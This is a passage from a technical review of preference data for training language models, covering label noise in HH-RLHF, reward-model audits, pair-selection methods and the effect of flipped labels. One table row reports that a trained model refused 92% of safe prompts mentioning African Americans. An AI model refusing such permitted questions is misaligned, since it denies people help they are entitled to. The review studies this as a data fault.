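Strictly, only a clear mistake is label noise. Careful people can choose different labels when a question is subjective or when they apply different criteria or thresholds. Harmful content and false or irrelevant content are faults of the candidate responses. When the new annotators disagreed with each other, the researchers attributed 94% of the cases to subjective questions, criteria or thresholds, and 2% to mistakes. When most annotators called both responses bad, harmful content accounted for 39% of the cases and false or irrelevant content for 36%.

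Clear mistakes were common only among the pairs that all eight models ranked against the original label. The researchers examined the pairs in this group where the new majority label also opposed the original, and classed 64% of them as mistakes. The published percentages are consistent with 21 mistakes among 33 such pairs, which would mean that about half of the 40 pairs sampled from the group were mistakes. The group makes up 7.1% of HH-RLHF, so mistakes of this kind would affect roughly 4% of the dataset.

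This estimate is rough because it is based on 40 pairs, half from each part, although the helpfulness part is much larger. It also leaves out mistakes in the other groups, so the total could be higher. According to the figures Yeh and colleagues report, the 64% is the share of examined pairs in this group that were mistakes, although they describe it as the share of all human mistakes that fall into the group.

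### A reward model that contradicts its own training data

A reward model should rank most pairs in its training data as labelled. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the HH-RLHF dataset with two versions of a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. One version had trained on three other datasets, and the other had trained on those three and HH-RLHF. The first ranked 57% of the 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs as labelled. The second ranked 74% as labelled and the other 26% the opposite way, even though it had trained on them.

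The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo judge whether each response was helpful and whether it was harmless, and compared its preferences with the human labels.

| Ranking before training on HH-RLHF | Ranking after | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| As labelled | As labelled | 48% | 86% |
| Against the label | As labelled | 26% | 74% |
| Against the label | Against the label | 18% | 34% |
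| As labelled | Against the label | 8% | 47% |

If these rates hold for all pairs in each row, both models contradict the human label on about 16% of the dataset. We would expect about 8% if each model disagreed with the labels independently of the other. Revel and colleagues conclude that the models share an understanding of helpfulness and harmlessness that differs from the labellers' on some pairs. Many of the labels that both models contradict may be wrong, but the models could also share a bias.

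The 26% disagreement rate is not an estimate of label noise, because the reward model has only 435 million parameters and may have failed to learn some correct labels. It may also have memorised some wrong ones, which would count as agreement. A larger model trained for longer could lower the figure even if the labels stayed the same.

GPT-4 Turbo's standard is also too uniform for this dataset, because the crowdworkers answered a different question in each of its two parts. When one response was more helpful and the other more harmless, the researchers applied the same rule to every pair, which can't match both questions.

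### What the labels reward

*SEAL* also estimates which features of a text the reward model learned to reward. GPT-4 Turbo marked which of 19 features each text had, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and refusal. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each feature changed the reward model's score with the others held constant, and gave each pair its own baseline to remove the effect of the prompt.

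Before training on HH-RLHF, the model scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful texts with the same other features. After training, it scored the harmless texts 2.09 points higher, with scores ranging from −8.5 to 6.2. The advantage of eloquent texts fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. The labels evidently contain a clear signal about harmlessness, despite the pairs in which neither response is good.

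*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different question by auditing subject matter. It sorted 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF by the main human value each one expressed. Information seeking was the most common, at 37%, followed by wisdom and knowledge at 31%. Well-being and peace accounted for 6%, and justice and rights for 3%. The five annotators applied the categories consistently, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85. Like kappa, this measure of agreement is corrected for chance.

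They then trained a classifier to sort the rest of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. People checked 500 of its results and found 84% correct. But the classifier treated chosen and rejected responses alike, so its results show the topics of the conversations without showing which kinds of response were preferred. A dataset could contain few texts about justice and still have the fairer response labelled as chosen every time. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens of each text. In a long conversation, those are probably the opening turns, which the chosen and rejected versions share.

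### Machine-labelled and mixed datasets

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) audits five datasets commonly used for DPO. TuluDPO is the preference data for Tülu 3, and ORPO is another general-purpose collection. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, and people rated those in HelpSteer. Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming tasks.

The researchers annotated every sample with Magpie, a framework in which a language model assigns labels according to set instructions. They used Llama 3.3 70B to label the type of task and the prompt's difficulty, quality, language and safety. They then scored both responses with a separate reward model, FsfairX, and counted how often the chosen response scored higher.

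In an audit of five datasets, a reward model scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one in only 70% to 80% of pairs in four of them. Its scores matched the labels more often in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, where missing features or syntax errors can make the worse response easy to recognise. A second reward model led to similar conclusions.

Djuhera and colleagues treat the disagreements as labeling errors, but also suggest that the responses in some pairs are nearly identical. Pairs with similar ratings could explain all the disagreement in UltraFeedback. Half of the pairs have ratings less than one point apart. If the reward model's choices were random on those pairs and matched the labels on the rest, they would contradict 25% of all labels, which is in the middle of the observed range. Counting disagreements separately for pairs with wide and narrow rating differences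 would show whether any clear preferences are wrong.

Djuhera and colleagues criticise the use of mean scores to turn HelpSteer's ratings into preference labels. HelpSteer rates each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If the mean includes all five, a longer or more complex response gains points even when the user wanted a short, simple one. HelpSteer's prompts are also weaker. Llama rated 35% of them average or worse, usually because they lacked context or left the user's intention unclear, but rated over 75% of the prompts in each of the other four datasets good or excellent.

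The researchers also used each dataset to train two models that had already learned from example answers. The table shows the change in average score over 14 benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Labels that match the reward model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 70–80% | +3.9 | +3.0 |
| ORPO | 70–80% | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 70–80% | +1.3 | +1.8 |
| HelpSteer | 70–80% | +0.4 | +0.5 |
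| Code-Preference-Pairs | More | +0.1 | +1.6 |

A high rate of agreement did not make a dataset more useful in general. Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score on the programming test HumanEval from 57.9 to 70.7, but lowered several of its reasoning and common-sense scores. The four other datasets had similar rates of agreement but very different effects. The datasets also differ in size and subject, so this comparison doesn't show that label errors are harmless.

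Djuhera and colleagues assembled a mixture called UltraMix from all five datasets. They selected pairs with good prompts, useful types of task and labels consistent with the reward scores, and removed redundant samples. UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and gave better results on key benchmarks. They report that filtering by prompt quality or reward alone was not enough. UltraMix changes the prompts, subjects and labels together, so its better results don't show how much the doubtful labels mattered.

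### Why noise estimates differ

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied Cleanlab to five datasets in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. Cleanlab flagged 38.97% of the samples in HH-RLHF, the highest noise estimate for that dataset, and 47.77% of those in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. It flagged much smaller shares of UltraFeedback (6.09%), HelpSteer (3.58%) and PKU-SafeRLHF (1.44%).

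The table collects the figures for HH-RLHF. The estimate of clear mistakes is the rough one calculated above.

| Source | What counts as a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | Clear mistake, according to new annotators | about 4% |
| Yeh and colleagues | None of eight reward models agrees with the label | 7.1% |
| Yeh and colleagues | At most three of the eight agree | 25.8% |
| Revel and colleagues | A reward model trained on the labels contradicts them | 26% |
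| Pan and colleagues | Cleanlab flags the sample | 39.0% |
| Yeh and colleagues | At least one of the eight models disagrees | 62.9% |

Changing the threshold for the same eight models moves the result from 7% to 63%. The two figures near 26% agree by coincidence, since one depends on the threshold the researchers chose and the other on how well a small model fitted its training data. The committee's figure for the harmlessness part alone, 38.96%, is almost the same as Cleanlab's result for the whole dataset, also by coincidence.

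Cleanlab's figure is higher mainly because the classifier probably had to predict whether a response was chosen without being given the other response in the pair. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, twice its 160,800 pairs, and their method scores one response at a time.

This makes correct labels look wrong. Suppose a classifier is given the exact quality of a response and the average quality for that prompt. If the response is above average, the best guess is that the labeller chose it. Under the normal model from the section on sampling, the other response is still better a quarter of the time, so the best possible guesses would contradict 25% of the labels even if every label were right. With labellers who follow the Bradley-Terry model, the share rises to about 35% at s = 1 and 41% at s = 0.5. These figures give only a rough size for the effect, because Cleanlab flags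 only confident contradictions and a real classifier doesn't have the exact quality. Still, the two Bradley-Terry figures are close to 39%, and they assume no careless labelling.

The same explanation fits UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF, which have ratings of single responses that Pan and colleagues divided into high and low. A classifier can predict these labels from one response alone. The reward model FsfairX contradicted 20% to 30% of the pair labels in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, while Cleanlab flagged only 4% to 6% of their single-response ratings. Both responses in a pair can be correctly rated "high" while their order remains uncertain.

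Other results contradict the highest estimates more directly. If 48% of the Stanford labels were wrong in unpredictable ways, no model could match more than 52% of them, but Meta's helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 matched 80%. A model that Yeh and colleagues trained on the original HH-RLHF labels matched 72% of its test labels. Unpredictable errors, including those on close pairs, can therefore affect at most about 28% of HH-RLHF labels. Systematic bias could add errors beyond this limit, because a model can learn to predict them.

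Estimates that use a reward model also include that model's errors. If the labels are wrong in a share e of pairs and the reference in a share f, independently, they disagree in a share

d = e + f − 2ef, so e = (d − f) / (1 − 2f).

With the committee's figure of 25.8%, about 20% of labels would be wrong if the committee erred in 10% of pairs, and about 10% if it erred in 20%. These estimates assume that the two sets of errors are independent, which is unlikely. If the reference favours long answers and the labellers don't, the audit counts every ranking changed by that bias as a human error. If both favour long answers, the audit misses the errors they share because it counts them as agreement. Committees have this problem too, especially when their members were trained on the same data, and UltraFeedback is a common choice for such models.

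For HH-RLHF, any outside reference also brings in a standard that the workers never received, as Buyl and colleagues' list of principles did.

Estimates of label noise tend to be lower when the labelling question has a clearer answer. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (2024) examined 11 datasets drawn from collections that include the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. It found and corrected errors in an average of 6.16% of labels, which mainly marked whether single comments or conversations were safe. This average can't serve as a noise rate for preference pairs, because a response can be correctly labelled both as unsafe and as the better of two.

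### Tracing faults to their causes

The next table assigns each fault to the candidate responses, the prompts or the annotation policy. Several have more than one cause.

| Fault | Dataset | Evidence | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither response is acceptable | HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | 88% of chosen responses are harmful or fail to answer | Candidates: the models rarely declined well. Policy: labellers still had to choose |
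| Clear mistakes | HH-RLHF | About half of the pairs that all eight models ranked against the label | Policy: no repeat label to catch slips |
| Careful people choose differently | HH-RLHF | Taste, criteria or thresholds explain 94% of the new annotators' disagreements | Prompts: missing context. Policy: no shared definition of "better" |
| Trained models refuse safe questions about some groups | HH-RLHF | GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts mentioning African Americans | Prompts: uneven use of identity terms. Candidates: chosen responses that fail to answer |
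| Requests meant to provoke harm are innocuous | HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | Questions about alphabet soup and the direction of time | Policy: no definition of harm for the people writing prompts |
| Labels conflict with reward scores | TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer | Disagreement on 20–30% of pairs | Candidates: many close pairs. Policy: errors by LLM judges, averaged ratings |
| Unclear requests | HelpSteer | 35% of prompts rated average or worse | Prompts: missing context or intention |

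Relabelling can correct clear mistakes, but it can't supply a good response when both candidates are bad. A developer who reused HH-RLHF's harmlessness prompts would need new responses as well as new labels.

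## Which pairs train the better model?

A model learns little from a correctly labeled pair if the two responses are almost identical, or if one is so bad that the label is obvious in advance. Statistical theory gives a rough idea of how much the two responses should differ in quality.

### How much one label can teach

Suppose that the quality of a response is a weighted sum of features, such as accuracy and clarity, and that training has to estimate the weights from labels. For a single feature, let z be the difference between the two responses and p the chance that a labeller prefers the first. The Fisher information measures how much one label adds to our knowledge of the weight:

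information = p(1 − p) × z²

With n such pairs, the variance of the best estimate is about 1/(n × information), so doubling the information in each pair reduces the variance as much as doubling the number of pairs. The factor z² is zero when the responses don't differ. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the label is a coin flip and close to zero when the label is nearly certain.

Widening the gap increases z² but reduces p(1 − p). Since the quality gap Δ is the weight multiplied by z, the information is highest where Δ × tanh(Δ/2) = 2. This occurs at a gap of about 2.4, where labellers prefer the better response about 92% of the time.

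| Quality gap | Labels favouring the better response | Information, compared with the best gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 2% |
| 1 | 73% | 45% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 93% |
| 5 | 99% | 38% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 5% |

A developer would need about 44 pairs with a gap of 0.2 to learn as much as from one pair with a gap of 2.4, which is about the optimum. But any gap between about 1.1 and 4.5 teaches at least half as much as the optimum. If s, the spread of one model's responses, is 1, pairing the best with the worst of four to eight samples gives an average gap near the optimum, while pairing two random samples gives about half that gap.

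The calculation assumes that quality is linear in known features and that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model without accidental errors or bias. If they reverse one label in ten at random, the best gap falls to about 1.8, and even at that gap a label carries less than half as much information as before. The formula also applies to estimating a reward, whereas DPO changes the probabilities of whole texts.

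With several features, a pair can be close either because its differences cancel out or because the responses hardly differ. Suppose accuracy and clarity both have a weight of 1, and one response is ahead by 2 on accuracy but behind by 2 on clarity. The gap is zero, so either response is equally likely to be preferred, but the information, summed over both features, is ¼ × (4 + 4) = 2. Repeated labels on such pairs show how people trade accuracy against clarity. If the same response were ahead by 2 on both features, the gap would be 4 and the information only 0.14. The two INFUSE sentences also have a gap of about zero, but they hardly differ on any feature, so their label provides almost no information. A rating difference does not distinguish these two kinds of close pair.

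### Training on easy and close pairs

Pang and colleagues split UltraFeedback's pairs into three groups by the difference in rating between the two responses. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 random pairs from each group and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Win rate rose with the rating difference, with or without an adjustment for length.

They also trained models on 2,000 pairs with exactly equal ratings. Llama's length-adjusted win rate fell from 3.7% to between 2.7% and 2.9%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 2.4% to between 3.3% and 4.2%. We would expect small changes in either direction from labels that carry no information about quality.

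Pang and colleagues suggest that close pairs do harm through likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. Their method, MixDPO, therefore starts by training with DPO on the easier pairs, from the widest rating difference to the narrowest, much as Lin and colleagues ordered pairs for their reward models. It then trains the model to imitate the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs with the smallest differences.

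On one chat benchmark, MixDPO gave Llama-3-8B a length-adjusted win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. On another, Arena-Hard, it did worse than DPO (16.6% against 20.4%), although the paper describes the improvement as consistent.

The gain on AlpacaEval also depends heavily on which pairs go into the second stage. When the researchers replaced the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth, the win rate dropped to 8.7%. When they instead raised the cut-off for the rating difference from 0.5 to 1.5, it dropped to 3.8%, about where the model had started. An LLM judge's ratings are hardly precise enough to separate neighbouring tenths of the data, so if the closeness of the two responses really caused the gain, replacing one tenth with the next should not remove it.

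Even if the gain is real, it doesn't show that the comparisons in close pairs are useful, because the second stage trains the model to imitate the chosen response without using the rejected one. Imitating the same number of chosen responses from easy pairs would show whether closeness matters, but the reported comparisons don't include that test.

### One measure, opposite advice

Gao and colleagues also advise against difficult pairs. They measure difficulty by DPO loss, order the pairs from low to high loss, and discard the hardest. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* instead recommends difficult pairs. It computes DPO scores for both responses using a model that has already had preference training, then keeps the 10% of pairs in which the chosen response's score exceeds the rejected one's by the least.

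The two measures are nearly the same. The DPO loss falls as the difference between the two scores grows, so the pairs with the smallest differences have the highest loss. The measures differ only in the model used to compute them. Both studies report that models largely agree on which pairs are difficult, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain why one study keeps the pairs that the other discards.

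The method is meant to find pairs near the boundary, where the model rates the two responses about equally. However, it ranks pairs by the signed difference, so pairs whose labels the model contradicts come first. In Djuhera and colleagues' audit, a reward model contradicted 20% to 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback. If the selecting model contradicts even 10%, the selected tenth consists entirely of pairs whose labels it contradicts. The model can learn something new from some of these labels, but others are wrong.

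The theoretical argument for the method is also incomplete because it doesn't account for how much the responses differ. It is based on the label being most uncertain when the gap is zero, as reflected in the factor p(1 − p), and on the multiplier in the DPO update being large there. But if the responses are identical, the push on one cancels the push on the other, however large the multiplier is.

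Despite these problems, models trained on the selected pairs got higher overall scores than models trained on random ones in every comparison. The researchers trained reward models based on Gemma 2 2B and tested them on RewardBench. They also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Reward model: selected 10% | Random 10% | All pairs | Language model: selected 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
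|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow (a machine-labelled mixture) | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

For language models, the advantage over random pairs is about one point. That is roughly the standard error Pang and colleagues report for similar win rates, so the agreement across all four datasets is more convincing than any single result. Training on a random selection of Skywork pairs also beat training on the full dataset, which suggests that the full dataset was not a strong baseline.

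The advantage for reward models is larger, but it doesn't extend to reasoning. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, models trained on the selected pairs did worse than those trained on random pairs for three of the four datasets. With Skywork, accuracy was 61% for the selected pairs, 63% for random pairs and 84% for the full dataset.

Results from the Stanford data support Gao and colleagues' warning about the very hardest pairs. The reward model scored 70.6 when trained on the hardest 10%, but only 62.8 when trained on the hardest 5%. The drop is unlikely to come from too little data, because 5% of this dataset is about 19,000 pairs, and a model trained on about 6,000 selected pairs from UltraFeedback scored 73.3. The very hardest pairs probably include many wrong labels, which the other pairs in the 10% selection can outweigh.

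The researchers report that their method also outperformed Gao and colleagues', but they describe that method as selecting pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, not as the loss-based procedure. Pang and colleagues did use the loss. In their runs with Llama-3-8B, discarding the hardest pairs raised the ordinary win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-adjusted rate was slightly lower than with DPO on all pairs (8.9% against 9.4%). Longer answers may therefore explain the improvement. After adjusting for length, each of the opposing recommendations relies on a difference of about one point.

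The next table shows how the measures would treat four pairs. When the DPO scores are equal, the loss is −log ½, or about 0.69.

| Pair | Rating difference | DPO score difference for a competent model | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyena pair as published | Wide | Large and positive | Low |
| Hyena pair, if the judge had rated the wrong answer higher | Wide | Large and negative | High |
| INFUSE pair | Zero | Near zero | About 0.69 |
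| Gao and colleagues' long sum | Wide, if the judge can do the sum | Near zero or negative | About 0.69 or higher |

Filtering by rating difference would remove only the INFUSE pair. Gao and colleagues' method would discard the mislabelled hyena pair first, while the opposite method would select it first. Neither method can distinguish the hyena pair from a correctly labelled sum that the model gets wrong, although the hyena label should be removed and the sum's label might be valuable to a model able to learn it.

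### Relevant and irrelevant differences

Two responses can differ in quality and in much else besides. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, try to measure how much of the difference is useful. Their distance-calibrated reward margin is

DCRM = (σ(r) − ½) / (e + d + 1)

where r is the chosen response's reward score minus the rejected one's. The distance e is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and d is the absolute difference in their log-probabilities under the model before training. A pair scores highly if a small change in the text makes a large difference in reward. The INFUSE pair would score about zero, since its reward difference is close to zero.

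DCRM divides by the amount of difference between the responses, whereas the Fisher information increases with it. In the linear model, irrelevant differences do no lasting harm if they are uncorrelated with quality, because they favour the chosen response as often as the rejected one. But they do harm if they consistently accompany the label, as formatting did in Curci and colleagues' single-pair datasets. A language model with limited data may also learn accidental differences that would average out over more pairs.

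To test the measure, Huang and Goyal trained several models on responses to UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Pairs used for DPO | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Highest- and lowest-scoring of five own samples | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Highest- and lowest-scoring of five from Gemma 2 9B | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Highest- and lowest-scoring of five from Mistral 7B | 15.5 | 19.4 |
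| One response each from Gemma and Mistral, labelled by a reward model | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| The same responses, with Gemma's always chosen | 13.3 | 10.3 |

Across a larger set of runs, a dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone and −0.55 for the difference in log-probability alone. DCRM therefore predicted improvement only slightly better than the log-probability difference, which does not measure quality.

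Huang and Goyal conclude that two responses from the same model make better pairs than responses from two models. But their comparison also varies the number of candidates. They chose the best and worst of five samples for the single-model pairs, and had only one sample from each model for the two-model pairs. Under the normal model, the best and worst of five samples are on average about twice as far apart as two random samples, which favours the single-model pairs.

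The last two rows avoid this problem and bear on whether a developer can simply label the stronger model's response as chosen. The reward model scored Gemma's response higher in about 70% of pairs. Labelling Gemma's response as chosen in every pair turned Llama 3.2's gain of 5.9 points into a loss of 3.8. Geng and colleagues found that such relabelling made little difference, but the two models that generated their responses came from the same family. Gemma and Mistral have different styles, and Huang and Goyal found that the trained models reproduced some of Gemma's stylistic features, such as its emojis.

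They also used DCRM to choose new pairs from the existing responses. For Llama 3.2's own samples, this reduced the average edit distance from 434 to 356 tokens and the reward difference by 15%. They report that the new pairs trained better models. Accepting a smaller reward gap to get more similar responses therefore seems worthwhile, at least when the original pairs were the extremes of five samples. As a side effect, DCRM favours short responses, since long ones need more edits.

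Another way to limit the gap is to avoid using the worst response as the rejected one. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) uses a rule from *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao and colleagues, 2025). A model writes 64 responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest reward becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is the one whose reward is closest to two standard deviations below the average.

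If rewards are normally distributed, the lowest of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule narrows the gap by only about 7%. It makes a bigger difference when a few responses are broken, for example because the model repeated a phrase until it reached the length limit. The rule would skip these responses, and labeling them as worse could teach the model little anyway. The rule is therefore a sensible protection against outliers, but it offers little support for using moderate gaps in general.

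### A wide gap or a good chosen response?

Selecting pairs with wide gaps usually also improves the chosen responses, because a response that is much better than another is likely to be good in absolute terms. Melikidze and colleagues' wide-gap pairs trained a much better language model than random pairs did, but their result doesn't show whether the wider gaps or the better chosen responses helped.

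Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, separated the effect of the chosen response's score from the effect of the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. They scored responses to UltraFeedback prompts with a reward model and built datasets that held either the chosen scores or the gaps roughly constant. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on these datasets with DPO and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, averaging over three runs.

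| Change to the dataset | Change in chosen score | Change in gap | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, wide gaps | +2.17 | +0.09 | +8.7 |
| Better chosen responses, narrow gaps | +3.03 | −0.15 | +7.1 |
| Worse rejected responses, better chosen set | 0 | +1.62 | +1.4 |
| Worse rejected responses, weaker chosen set | 0 | +3.17 | +0.8 |

Raising the chosen response's reward by one point increased the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 points, while lowering the rejected response's reward by the same amount increased it by less than one point. This is strong evidence that the chosen response matters more once the gap between the two is wide enough.

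This result seems to contradict Geng and colleagues, who trained the same model and found that the gap mattered more. But their gains levelled off beyond a certain gap, and most of the gaps in this experiment may have been past that point. The two studies use different scales, so we can't check this directly. The results also depend on the benchmark. In another of Pan and colleagues' experiments, improving the chosen response from the second-lowest to the highest of five quality levels raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected response from the second-highest to the lowest level raised it by 2.9. Averaged over all five benchmarks, the gains were 4.4 and 2.3 points, so the rejected response matters more, relative to the chosen one, than AlpacaEval alone suggests.

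The paper explains the importance of the chosen response with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss. If chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, the probability that this model gives a response y is proportional to

π_ref(y) × (π_w(y) / π_l(y))^(1/β)

where π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model, and π_w(y) and π_l(y) are the probabilities that a chosen or a rejected response is y. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to π_w. The trained model then writes exactly like the chosen responses, and can't do better.

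However, developers usually set β much lower. At β = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so if a response is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected, its probability rises about a thousandfold relative to that of a response equally common in both. Under the formula, a model can therefore go far beyond the chosen responses, as one did when it was trained on pairs with three and two headings and learned to write 81. Training normally stops well before the loss reaches its minimum, but the quality of the chosen responses does not strictly limit the quality of the model's.

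### Should the trained model write the candidates?

A developer can collect pairs from the model being trained (on-policy pairs) or reuse a pool of other models' responses. On-policy pairs include the model's own mistakes, but they cost more because the developer has to generate and label new responses for every model. They are also limited to what the model can already write.

Sun and colleagues compared the two sources over two rounds of training. They took the pool responses from UltraFeedback and used one preference model, PairRM, to label all pairs, so the labelling standard stayed constant. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last column shows how often PairRM preferred the model's own response to one from the pool.

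| Model at the start of the round | Before | After pool pairs | After own pairs | Own response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40% |
| Zephyr 7B after a round on pool pairs | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 66% |
| Zephyr 7B after a round on its own pairs | 13.7 | 22.2 | 19.2 | 58% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23% |

Zephyr did best when trained on pool pairs first and then on its own. Sun and colleagues infer that alignment has two stages, in which a model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer and later needs high-quality responses near the limit of its ability. They suggest using on-policy pairs once the model's own responses win more than half of the comparisons (last column). This rule picked the better source in eight of nine cases across the three models. The exception was Zephyr after a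 round of training on its own pairs.

A simpler explanation for the rule is that developers should use whichever source writes better responses. That would fit Pan and colleagues' finding about chosen responses, but it can't explain all of Sun and colleagues' results. They also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were better than the pool's responses but less varied. In the first round, Zephyr's win rate rose to only 13.5%, compared with 20.8% for the pool. In the second round, after Zephyr had trained on the pool, the Llama-3 pairs did better, at 29.3% against 23.8%.

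Sun and colleagues attribute the first result to variety. The quality gap within each pair could also be the cause, since two responses from one model tend to be closer in quality than two from a mixed pool. Selecting Llama pairs with the same quality gaps as the pool pairs would separate the two explanations.

A small share of on-policy data may be enough. Pan and colleagues mixed responses from the trained model into the rejected side of their UltraFeedback pairs. With good chosen responses, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and 20% gave nearly the same result. With poor chosen responses, the 10% share raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%. The benefit didn't extend to every benchmark, since TruthfulQA scores fell by about two points with good chosen responses.

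They also tested an extreme case in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the model writes every rejected response as it trains. In this case, when β is small, the DPO update is approximately the same as imitating the chosen responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The two methods gave win rates of 37.6% and 35.8%. On-policy rejected responses therefore add little if the chosen ones are already much better than anything the model writes.

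In CROCO, Zhang and colleagues had two multilingual models write both responses in every pair, using the sweet-spot rule. According to one LLM judge, the trained models beat their original versions in all seven main languages, with win rates of 54% to 58% for EuroLLM-9B and 55% to 66% for the 3-billion-parameter Aya model. With a second judge, Aya's win rate fell below 50% in Danish and English. The researchers report that using another model's responses reduced the benefit.

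Their results on structured tests, such as reading comprehension, are less clear. The average score rose in 10 of 14 settings for EuroLLM-9B. For Aya, the text reports improvement in 11 of 14, but the published scores rose in only seven, and no change was larger than 0.6 points.

On-policy pairs are also harder to label. At s = 1, attentive labellers prefer the worse response in about 27% of pairs from one model, compared with 22% of pairs from a pool of models whose average quality varies as much as the quality of each model's own responses. Zhang and colleagues avoided close pairs by generating 64 responses per prompt, which came to 1.28 million responses per language for 20,000 prompts. A reward model has to label that many responses, so its biases affect the pairs.

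## How much harm do wrong labels do, and can they be removed?

Suppose a labeller prefers the better response with probability p, and an accident then reverses each label with probability e, whatever the pair contains. The better response ends up as the chosen one if a right label survives or a wrong label gets reversed:

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, p′ is 0.74. In log-odds, the quality gap appears to fall by roughly half, from 2.2 to about 1.05. The formula also gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½), so the better response stays ahead in every pair as long as e is below one half. With enough data, a model would rank responses in the same order as it would with clean labels.

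The cost is the amount of data needed. On close pairs, finding the better response takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

| Labels reversed at random | A gap of 1 looks like | A gap of 3 looks like | Labels needed on close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.83 | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 0.57 | 1.22 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.76 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.19 | 0.37 | 25 times |

If 20% of labels are reversed, even a response that is always better loses a fifth of its comparisons, so the measured reward gap between two responses cannot exceed about 1.4 in log-odds. In reinforcement learning, the reward model will then score a disastrous answer hardly lower than a poor one.

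### Experiments with random flips

Shen and colleagues randomly flipped labels in four datasets, then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept 78.9% to 95.4% of their best accuracy. Their predicted probabilities also moved towards one half, and the average gap between these probabilities and the actual results on UltraFeedback fell from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the models had been overconfident before.

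The figures for accuracy kept understate the loss, because random guessing would also keep a large share. Reward models match about 72% of the labels in HH-RLHF, and guessing, which matches 50%, would keep 69% of that accuracy. The lowest figure, 78.9%, is for the base version of Llama 2 7B on this dataset. If its best accuracy was also 72%, it fell to about 57%, and the model lost more than two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The models are also old, from 2022 and 2023, and the experiment doesn't show how wrong labels would affect larger or newer ones.

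Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, report that wrong labels have almost no effect on DPO, but their experiment can't show that DPO tolerates noise. They trained Zephyr 7B on labels from GPT-4 Turbo and measured its score on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark with an LLM judge. The model scored 6.75 before DPO, 6.99 after DPO with the original labels, 7.08 with half of them flipped and 6.98 with three quarters flipped. The score barely changed even though labels carry no information about quality when half are flipped, and favour the worse response when three quarters are. DPO with the original labels had also raised the score by only 0.24, so bad labels could not have reduced the benefit by much.

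Newer experiments show more damage. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with six methods designed for noisy labels, including their own. With 30% of labels flipped, four of the six models won only 27% to 39% of comparisons against a model trained with ordinary DPO on unflipped labels. The Vicuna benchmark they used has only 80 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of five or six points, but these four are too far below 50% to be chance.

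### When errors depend on the pair

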